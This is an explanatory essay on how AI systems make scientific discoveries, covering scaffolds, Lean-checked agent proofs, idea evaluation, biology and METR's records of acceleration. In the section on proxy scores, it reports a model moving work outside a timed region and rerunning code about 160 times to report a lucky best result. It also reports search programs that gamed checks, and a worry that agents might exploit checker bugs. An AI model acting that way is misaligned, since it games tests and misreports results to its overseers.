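| For the best scores | Yes | 1,203 |

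Building on earlier programs made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast, and training for the best scores then made it another 1.7 times as fast. Training without building on earlier programs barely helped, probably because a single answer was too short to get from slow code to very fast code. But these figures come from one task, and TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry in a second kernel competition.

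### Teams of agents under an exact checker

When Lean checks the proof, a scaffold can divide one very large proof among many agents, which are models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

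A month later, the company Axiom Math announced an even larger project in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The theorem classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, and its human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days.

Lean makes it practical to divide the work because an agent can state a lemma, leave its proof blank and use it elsewhere. Another agent can prove the lemma in the meantime. Neither has to check the other's proofs, since Lean rejects faulty steps and reports any proofs that are still blank. But Lean cannot catch a definition that doesn't match the intended concept, and in a large team one such mistake could waste the work of many agents. People therefore still have to check the definitions and the final statement. They also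 have to choose the theorem and direct the agents.

Translating a known proof into Lean is a much narrower search than finding a new one. Mathematicians had already worked out which lemmas each theorem needs and how they fit together, so every lemma that Lean accepts brings the agents closer to a complete proof, whereas a lemma proved for an open problem may not help. The agents still had to supply steps that Lean requires and written proofs leave out, and the work on finite simple groups exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. But these projects are better evidence of how well agents can carry out a plan than of how well they can find one.

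### How much comes from the scaffold

On one task, making a kernel run faster, a better scaffold helped about as much as a better model. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best speedup of 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times with an experimental one, according to the model's system card, quoted by Cunningham. Anthropic treats a speedup of 300 times as equal to 40 hours of expert work, and took the result as a sign that its tools were limiting performance more than the model was. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 399 times with the standard scaffold, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results. So the new scaffold multiplied the speedup by 2.2 and the new model by 2.1. But these are the best results on a single task, and a scaffold can raise a best result just by using more compute.

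A fairer test gives the scaffold and repeated sampling the same amount of computing. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary scaffolds with repeated sampling on five tasks, mostly using the small model gpt-5-mini. Each scaffold proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because its prompt includes earlier programs, while each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of proposals therefore gives the scaffold about six times as much computing. If successes are rare, each scaffold proposal must be about six times as likely to succeed for the scaffold to match repeated sampling on the same number of tokens.

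When Oved and colleagues gave both methods equal numbers of tokens and excluded programs that cheated, the scaffolds beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and lost slightly in one. The scaffolds won the other three by 23–28%, all on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good program kept improving it on that problem, as also seems to be true of the kernel that TTT-Discover wrote. The study may understate the value of scaffolds, because they were still improving at the end of the comparison, when sampling had almost stopped.

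*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reached a similar conclusion on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. With $20 per problem, independent sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open scaffold, on four problems. A simple method that showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did at least as well on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so some of these results may be luck. The best of the three methods found 438 spheres in 11 dimensions, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance.

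How people set up the problem made a larger difference. On one problem in analysis, AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimise. With this version, all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement almost 20 times as large as the first. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs with expert advice, but in only one of three without it.

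A scaffold can also partly make up for a weaker model. On another problem in analysis, TTT-Discover reached a bound of 1.50525 with an open model of eight billion parameters. AlphaEvolve's first result, using Google's Gemini 2.0 models, was slightly worse at 1.50530, though AlphaEvolve later reached 1.50317.

### When the score is only a proxy

All these systems need a score or verdict that a computer can produce, so AlphaEvolve cannot work on problems where a person has to carry out each experiment. TTT-Discover is more restricted because it needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, so a check that only accepts or rejects is not enough.

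If the score measures exactly what people want, a high score is a discovery. For example, one geometry problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible, and any arrangement that beats the record is a new result. Often, though, the score is a proxy for the real goal, and a search will find solutions that score well without meeting that goal.

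In one task used by Oved and colleagues, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they would finish quickly. The scaffold's highest-scoring program seemed five times as good as the best from sampling, but it had scheduled only three transactions. After a check for missing transactions, the scaffold's advantage fell to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick, because the scaffold had kept choosing them as parents. In another task, programs planned cheap ways to send data, and the simulator calculated the cost from figures that the programs themselves supplied. Some plans passed a check that all the data had arrived but were charged only a fraction of the true cost.

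A capable model can find such flaws without an evolutionary search. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview, when tested on how fast it could make a training program run, moved the work outside the part of the program that the test timed. In another case, after it finished improving a piece of code, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a result at least two standard deviations below the average has a 2.3% chance of occurring on any one run, but more than a 97% chance of occurring at least once in 160 runs.

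Any search that keeps the best of many noisy scores can make this mistake without cheating. Gideoni and colleagues compared automatic searches for scaffolds that would solve AIME problems. The searches tested each candidate on only three passes through the problems. The chosen scaffolds were less accurate when the researchers tested them ten times, and a simple majority vote among several answers did better on new problems than any of these scaffolds.

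When real tests are expensive, a search may also need predicted scores to decide what to test. In *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a statistical model predicts how well each untested design will do and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The system tests only the most promising or informative designs, then uses the results to correct its predictions. On a task that involved balancing several properties of a molecule, this improved a combined measure of quality by 62% over a language model that reflected on its own results. The predicted score is also a proxy, but regular tests keep it from drifting far from the measured score.

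Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. The single-cell task scored programs on how well they predicted part of the data from the rest. Eric Sun of MIT, who reviewed TTT-Discover's program for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, considered it a sensible improvement on an established method, but warned that better scores might not lead to new biological insights. To find out, biologists would have to use the program in their own research and compare what they learn with what existing methods show.

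## Research where checking is slow, costly or a matter of judgement

A scaffold such as AlphaEvolve needs a computer to score every proposal. Most researchers can't score their ideas this way. They may have to work on an idea for months to find out whether it is good, so they must first judge which ideas deserve the time.

### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University compared experts' ideas for new ways of prompting language models with ideas from a language model. Forty-nine researchers contributed ideas, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or the model had produced them. The model's ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent looked up relevant papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in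 a tournament. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts'.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Twenty-four received an idea from the model and 19 received one from an expert. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and then wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

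The table shows the average scores out of ten for these 43 ideas.

| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the experts' on all four measures before the work was done, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell by between one and two points, significantly more than the experts' scores on each measure. The experts' final lead was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. So the study is good evidence that the model's advantage disappeared, but weaker evidence that the experts' ideas were better.

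Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out, and Si and colleagues found that they often assumed success. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see when a method hardly beat a simpler one, cost too much to run or lacked a proper comparison. To save time, the researchers also changed six of the model's ideas by replacing human ratings of the results with automatic ones, but leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

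The way the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. Suppose an idea's apparent promise is the sum of its real quality and its surface appeal, and that these two are independent and follow bell curves of equal spread. An idea that looks two points better than average is then, on average, only one point better in quality. An agent that picks the most promising-looking of thousands of ideas will therefore tend to pick ones with a lot of surface appeal. An expert who thinks of a few ideas and submits one selects much less strongly for apparent promise.

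The fall in novelty scores is odd, because an experiment cannot change whether somebody had the idea before. Perhaps reviewers found it easier to recognise an old method once they had the full paper and code. Scores given before the work mostly correlated only weakly with scores given after it, and for the model's ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. These experts were therefore not very accurate judges of untested ideas. Replacing them with models might not help, since *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models' reviews concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty compared with experts' reviews.

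The result is little evidence of how good models' ideas are now, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models and ideas for prompts are a narrow kind of research. The difficulty of judging an idea from its description is less likely to have changed, because human judges have it as well as the model.

### Choosing the next experiment

Early results on a problem can guide later experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models use these results. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark covers only the last two, which the paper calls experimental taste.

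They measure this taste by how much computing it saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. If the model runs out of time before reaching the expert's final score, the calculation uses the model's final score and the time the expert took to reach that score.

The benchmark has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only describes experiments, which separates its taste from its programming skill. Another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one H100 processor and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had the same limits and coding model. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best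 attempt became the standard for it.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth of what an expert's did. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier often varies widely between tasks. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores without considering the time taken, the doubling time was 14.6 months. So models' speed at reaching an expert's result has improved much faster than their ability to surpass it.

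Few of these gains came from new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Some only tuned a standard recipe, others combined published methods, and a few altered a published method. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Of those, 20% tuned a standard recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% altered one. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent much.

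The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. This did limited harm in TasteVal, where scores have little noise, but it would be a serious weakness in a field with noisier measurements.

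Models can also avoid running some experiments by predicting their results. On 1,173 experiments from the benchmark, the best models closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the most accurate prediction possible. Thinking longer may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It was then about 1.4 times as efficient, although the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

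TasteVal leaves out much of what makes research difficult. Every task sets a problem that somebody has already judged worth solving, and scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes. In a further experiment on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding the scoring rule and all the scores, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress.

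| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by half or more. This is unusually direct evidence about the effect of feedback, because the models and the problems stayed the same and only the feedback got worse. But there were only four tasks, and neither fall was statistically significant. It is also unclear how much worse the experts would have done without scores, because they had worked with them.

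### Why biology is hard to close into a loop

In AI research, a computer can usually run the experiment, but in most of biology somebody has to grow cells, treat animals or follow patients. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast this with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money. They note that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but they describe the full loop, in which a result leads to a revised hypothesis and another experiment, as still often anecdotal. The feedback is sparse and noisy, and each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

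Noise alone has a moderate cost. If an experiment gives a yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability e, it provides at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits of information. A perfect experiment provides one bit, and one that is wrong 20% of the time provides 0.28. It takes about ten perfect experiments to single out one of 1,000 hypotheses, if each can rule out half of those that remain. With 20% errors, it takes at least 36 on average.

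Delay makes a far larger difference. If each of those 36 tests took a laboratory a week, running them one after another would take more than eight months. The laboratory could run many experiments in parallel, but then it could not use the result of one to design the next.

A biological test may also fail to show which part of a hypothesis was wrong. If a compound that should kill a bacterium has no effect, it may have bound to the wrong protein, never entered the cell, or been broken down by the cell. Finding out why takes more experiments, each with its own delays and errors. Lean, by contrast, reports the step at which a proof fails.

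Yu and colleagues use a statistical model to decide which designs are worth testing, which can save some of the expense. In an antibody design task where lower binding energy is better, their system reached an energy 18.2% lower than a language model that only reflected on its results, after 200 evaluations each. But such predictions are reliable only for designs that resemble ones already tested, so a really new kind of design still needs real tests. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish exploration, which tests uncertain designs of a known kind, from discovery, which brings in designs the search could not previously reach or model.

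Some biological questions have clear tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a project in which Claude designed proteins that attach to chosen targets. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about one in four. The project had two advantages over most biology. Existing programs could predict the shapes of proteins well enough to remove many bad candidates, and binding is a specific property that a laboratory can measure. Finding out whether a protein that binds would make a useful medicine takes much longer.

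### The pattern that 950 agents found

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a more open-ended search in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, which describes the result as Claude's own discovery, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. It includes an array, a row of DNA repeats that stores the guides that direct where an enzyme cuts.

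In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how Anthropic's team asked Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, with no human input, they found about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

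An agent made the main finding during a side investigation, while reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme gene from a virus that infects bacteria. It wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. The system, which Anthropic named ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases), consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats.

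Anthropic's scientists then confirmed in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In data that others had published on a virus of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these molecules made up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the virus seems to use the array for something. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Nobody knows what ART does, and there is no evidence that it edits genes.

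Many biologists objected to the word "discovery". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) points out that the enzyme was already known, and only the pattern around it was supposed to be new. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Others were more positive, including the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang, who is quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) calling the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

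The pattern may not be new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre says he described it in unpublished doctoral work at the University of Copenhagen, and told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, but he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he could not prove that it did. Anthropic denies having learned from his conversations with Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the press coverage. Outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings because Mestre's work is unpublished.

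Critics also dispute how much of the work was Claude's. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are very good at grunt work when experts direct them, and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The agents ran without human input for most of a day, but people had chosen the enzyme family, which removed most of the database from the search, and people ran the experiments. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change, because an agent took a broad instruction and judged for itself what was interesting.

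ART is not yet a discovery, if a discovery has to be correct, useful and new. The array exists and produces RNA, but nobody yet knows whether it is useful, and its novelty is disputed. It could still lead to a discovery. As Anthropic notes, biologists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA and found uses for it later. The search took less than a day, but working out what the system does will take far longer, and the other 18 reports would need their own laboratory work.

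### Surprise as a reward

Anthropic's agents had to judge for themselves which patterns were interesting. A more formal approach is to reward results by their Bayesian surprise, which is how much they change a model's estimate of whether a hypothesis is true. AutoDiscovery, a 2025 system, uses this reward to search existing data sets for findings. A language model proposes a hypothesis, and a program tests it on the data.

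The system asks a model repeatedly, both before and after the test, whether the hypothesis is true. The five possible replies range from "definitely false" (scored 0) to "definitely true" (scored 1). If the average reply is 0.3 before the test and 0.8 after it, the model's belief has moved by 0.5. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, count any movement of at least 0.3 as a surprise.

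This reward can count nearly the same finding as surprising more than once, because the model's initial belief about each hypothesis doesn't take earlier findings into account. Suppose AutoDiscovery finds, unexpectedly, that a group of fish evolves faster in small lakes. It may then test shallow lakes, then lakes in one region, and earn a new reward each time. Agarwal and colleagues asked experts to review hypotheses that had counted as surprising. The experts judged that earlier findings had already given evidence about 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

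To correct for this, Agarwal and colleagues showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its first belief. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53. The model could therefore have expected more than a third of the apparent discoveries from its own earlier results.

Rewarding the corrected surprise alone did not improve the search, which found almost exactly as many real surprises as before. The reward determined which line of research to extend, but the system then picked at random from hypotheses it had already written for that line. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the random choice with two rules. The system now discards a hypothesis if earlier findings already change the model's belief in it by more than 0.2, and it favours hypotheses that differ most from those already tested. Together, the rules raised the number of corrected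 surprises by 31% on average across five data sets.

Even a good measure of surprise doesn't measure discovery. A result can be surprising because the model lacks knowledge that specialists have, or because the test program contains a mistake. Surprising results are also more likely to be wrong than expected ones, because fewer surprising hypotheses are true and false positives therefore make up a larger share of the apparent successes. And a true, surprising result may still be useless. Rewarding surprise can direct a search towards results worth examining, but people or further experiments have to determine whether they are discoveries.

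### More hypotheses than anyone can test

If models make it easier to produce hypotheses but not to test them, untested hypotheses will accumulate. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that generating many hypotheses without reliable ways to check them could hold science back.

A longer list of hypotheses can help even a laboratory that already has more than it can test. If a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses, the laboratory still tests eight, and the backlog grows by 12 a month. It learns more only if the eight it picks from the 20 are better than the eight it would have picked from the ten. If it picks at random, it learns no more than before when the new hypotheses are as good as the old ones, and less when they are worse.

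The value of extra hypotheses therefore depends on how well someone can judge them before testing, and the experts in the Stanford study did this poorly. TasteVal is more encouraging, because the models it tested predicted the results of experiments with some success. But those models could use earlier scores from the same project, and a laboratory choosing between unrelated hypotheses would not have such scores.

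### Answers that nobody understands

A verifier can show that an answer is right without showing why. Lean can accept a proof that nobody has followed, and a clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how it works. People disagree about whether such an answer adds to human knowledge, and about whether the system that produced it should be called a discoverer.

In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that credit for a discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, whatever goes on inside the discoverer. They reject the view of what they call the Cognitivist, who holds that a discoverer must have certain mental capacities, such as competence, awareness of its own thinking or a general understanding of the subject. On that view, AI systems lack these capacities and so cannot be discoverers, however good their results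 are.

Even if they are right about credit, such a discovery might not add much to what people know. The argument for counting a verified answer as knowledge is that others can rely on it. Mathematicians can use a theorem that Lean has checked without reading its proof, as most already do with other theorems. But somebody has usually understood the proofs of those other theorems and can explain them. If nobody understands the proof, mathematicians learn that the theorem is true but may learn nothing that helps with the next problem.

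After a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, mathematicians who worked through its argument strengthened the result and used similar methods to settle another of his problems. Their understanding made the proof much more useful, although it was already correct. Future models might do this follow-up work too. Progress could then continue with less human understanding, but people would find it harder to direct.

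Where no exact checker exists, scientists also rely partly on understanding to check results. A trial shows that a drug worked for the patients in it, and knowing the mechanism helps a doctor judge whether it will work for someone older or with another disease. In the case of ART, biologists can know that the repeats produce RNA without knowing how to use them. If they knew what the enzyme did, they could predict how it would behave in a new setting and test the prediction. So a verified answer that nobody understands is worth more in mathematics than in biology, because a proof covers every case in the theorem, while an experiment directly covers only the cases tested.

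## Which fields have sped up, and whether the explanation fits

If the quality of feedback largely determines where models make discoveries, fields with exact and inexpensive checks should have sped up the most. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collected public records of discoveries and looked for changes in slope. It took January 2026 as the point when AI's effects might start to show. This method can detect an acceleration even if nobody discloses using AI, but a change in slope can have other causes, and the records contain only what people publish. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

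### What the records showed by August 2026

The sharpest rise was in reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The yearly rate in the table is calculated as if reports continued at the same pace for the rest of 2026. The program curl transfers data over the internet, and the OpenSSL library encrypts it.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Counted up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
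|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI clearly contributed to the rise at OpenSSL, where METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws. At Microsoft, AI is credited in only 26 of the 1,927 reports. Either people there seldom mention AI, or most of the rise has another cause, such as more people looking for flaws.

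The danger has probably grown less than the number of reports. METR found that the rise was generally smaller for more serious flaws. At curl, 12 of the 15 reports linked to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21, but reports above the lowest rating also rose, from 2 to 14. By one count, reports of all flaws rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10%. That difference may shrink, because attackers sometimes take years to exploit a flaw. The dates are also imprecise, because Microsoft's records show when it fixed and disclosed a flaw, not when someone found it.

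In mathematics, researchers posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025. But a paper may not contain a discovery, so METR also counted solutions to problems on existing lists. In 2026, AI helped settle the Jacobian conjecture, from Stephen Smale's 1998 list, and one problem and half of another from Ben Green's list of 100. The rise was clearer in the longer list of Erdős problems, but METR had to estimate the date of each solution from the paper cited for it, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for unknown reasons. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no rise. METR concluded that mathematics had probably sped up, but it called the evidence from the lists weak.

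METR found no clear change in seven series that track improvements to algorithms. Two of them are speed records for training small AI models. The chess program Stockfish was still gaining about 50 rating points a year, as it had since 2013. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four releases from 2022 to 2025. The record in a contest to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia had stood since October 2023, and better solutions to a public library of optimisation problems were arriving no faster than before. The last series is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339.

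### Four results and the feedback behind them

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. One map that has such a determinant and sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it.

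In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the counterexample. A computer can check any proposed counterexample almost at once, so exact feedback was available during the search. But a map made of three polynomials of degree seven in three variables has up to 360 coefficients, and even if each could be only −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 such maps. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

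The exponent for matrix multiplication had barely changed until 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). One of them gives a method for multiplying two large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, with a proof in Lean. This lowered the exponent by 0.12, about 50 times as much as the six earlier improvements combined. In November OpenAI proved that no method can lower the exponent further, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

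In principle, a search for faster methods can use the exponent each method implies as a score. The November result had no such score, because it is a claim about every possible method and only a proof can establish it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that most of the October results came from a single prompt, so people probably gave the model little guidance.

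The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with n variables that can each be true or false. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets a list of conditions, each of which involves three of them. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the hypothesis, from 1999, says every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October OpenAI's model found a method whose running time, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, is at most

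2^(K n log log n / √log n)

for some constant K. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this eventually beats 2^(cn) for any c. A Lean proof confirms a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Anthropic had a similar result at almost the same time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October after writing 14 million tokens, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result also has a Lean proof. Two laboratories are unlikely to have reached such similar results within days of each other purely by luck.

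Timing the new method on real problems could not have guided the search. The fraction in the exponent shrinks so slowly that it is still 0.97 for a million variables, if the logarithms are to base two. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. A scaffold such as AlphaEvolve, which scores programs by running them, would have measured no improvement. The model had to find the method by reasoning, as in the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

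The Riemann hypothesis states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spread. AI systems had already made partial progress on it. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, though it did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had also proved that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 from the line.

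The full proof took Alpöge and Claude from 6 October to 16 November. It builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that reach zero many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes finding a simple case where two different ideas worked together and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated zeros with a very long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

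Lean could confirm individual steps during this work, but choosing a direction depended on Alpöge's judgement. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent results by AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) counts about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it. A version in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages. A day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the Lean proof was correct. Volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed that its final theorem matched the standard definition of the hypothesis, and run the proof through several independent checkers.

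Lean's developers had long recommended using several proof checkers in case one had a bug, but AI made the concern more pressing. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that reports of bugs in Lean's own checkers briefly rose. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unprompted, but built a checker that is proven never to accept a false proof. It was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

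### Where the explanation falls short

The search spaces for these four results were enormous, so a large search space does not by itself prevent discovery. Discovery depends instead on the effective size of the space for the model, which varies with how often the model proposes something useful. Earlier mathematics helped reduce that size, as Stepanov's method did for the Riemann hypothesis.

An exact check isn't enough, either. Computational Complexity reports that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it received before the October release. Proofs of the rest could have been checked in much the same way, so the quality of the final check doesn't explain why the model solved some problems and not others. The agent described in The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) checks each step in Lean, but solved only 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it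 attempted and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers.

A likely reason is coverage, since the model may almost never propose the idea that a proof needs. This could be why P versus NP remains open. The problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A proof would be as easy to verify as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. But in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, because he believes it requires new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

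Models also don't always need a formal check to make a discovery. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains that results about classes of problems are hard to write in Lean because even an obvious claim about running time can take a long formal proof. OpenAI first released one such result, that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory, without a Lean proof. A formal proof followed within days. In such cases, the formal check mainly gives other people a reason to trust the result.

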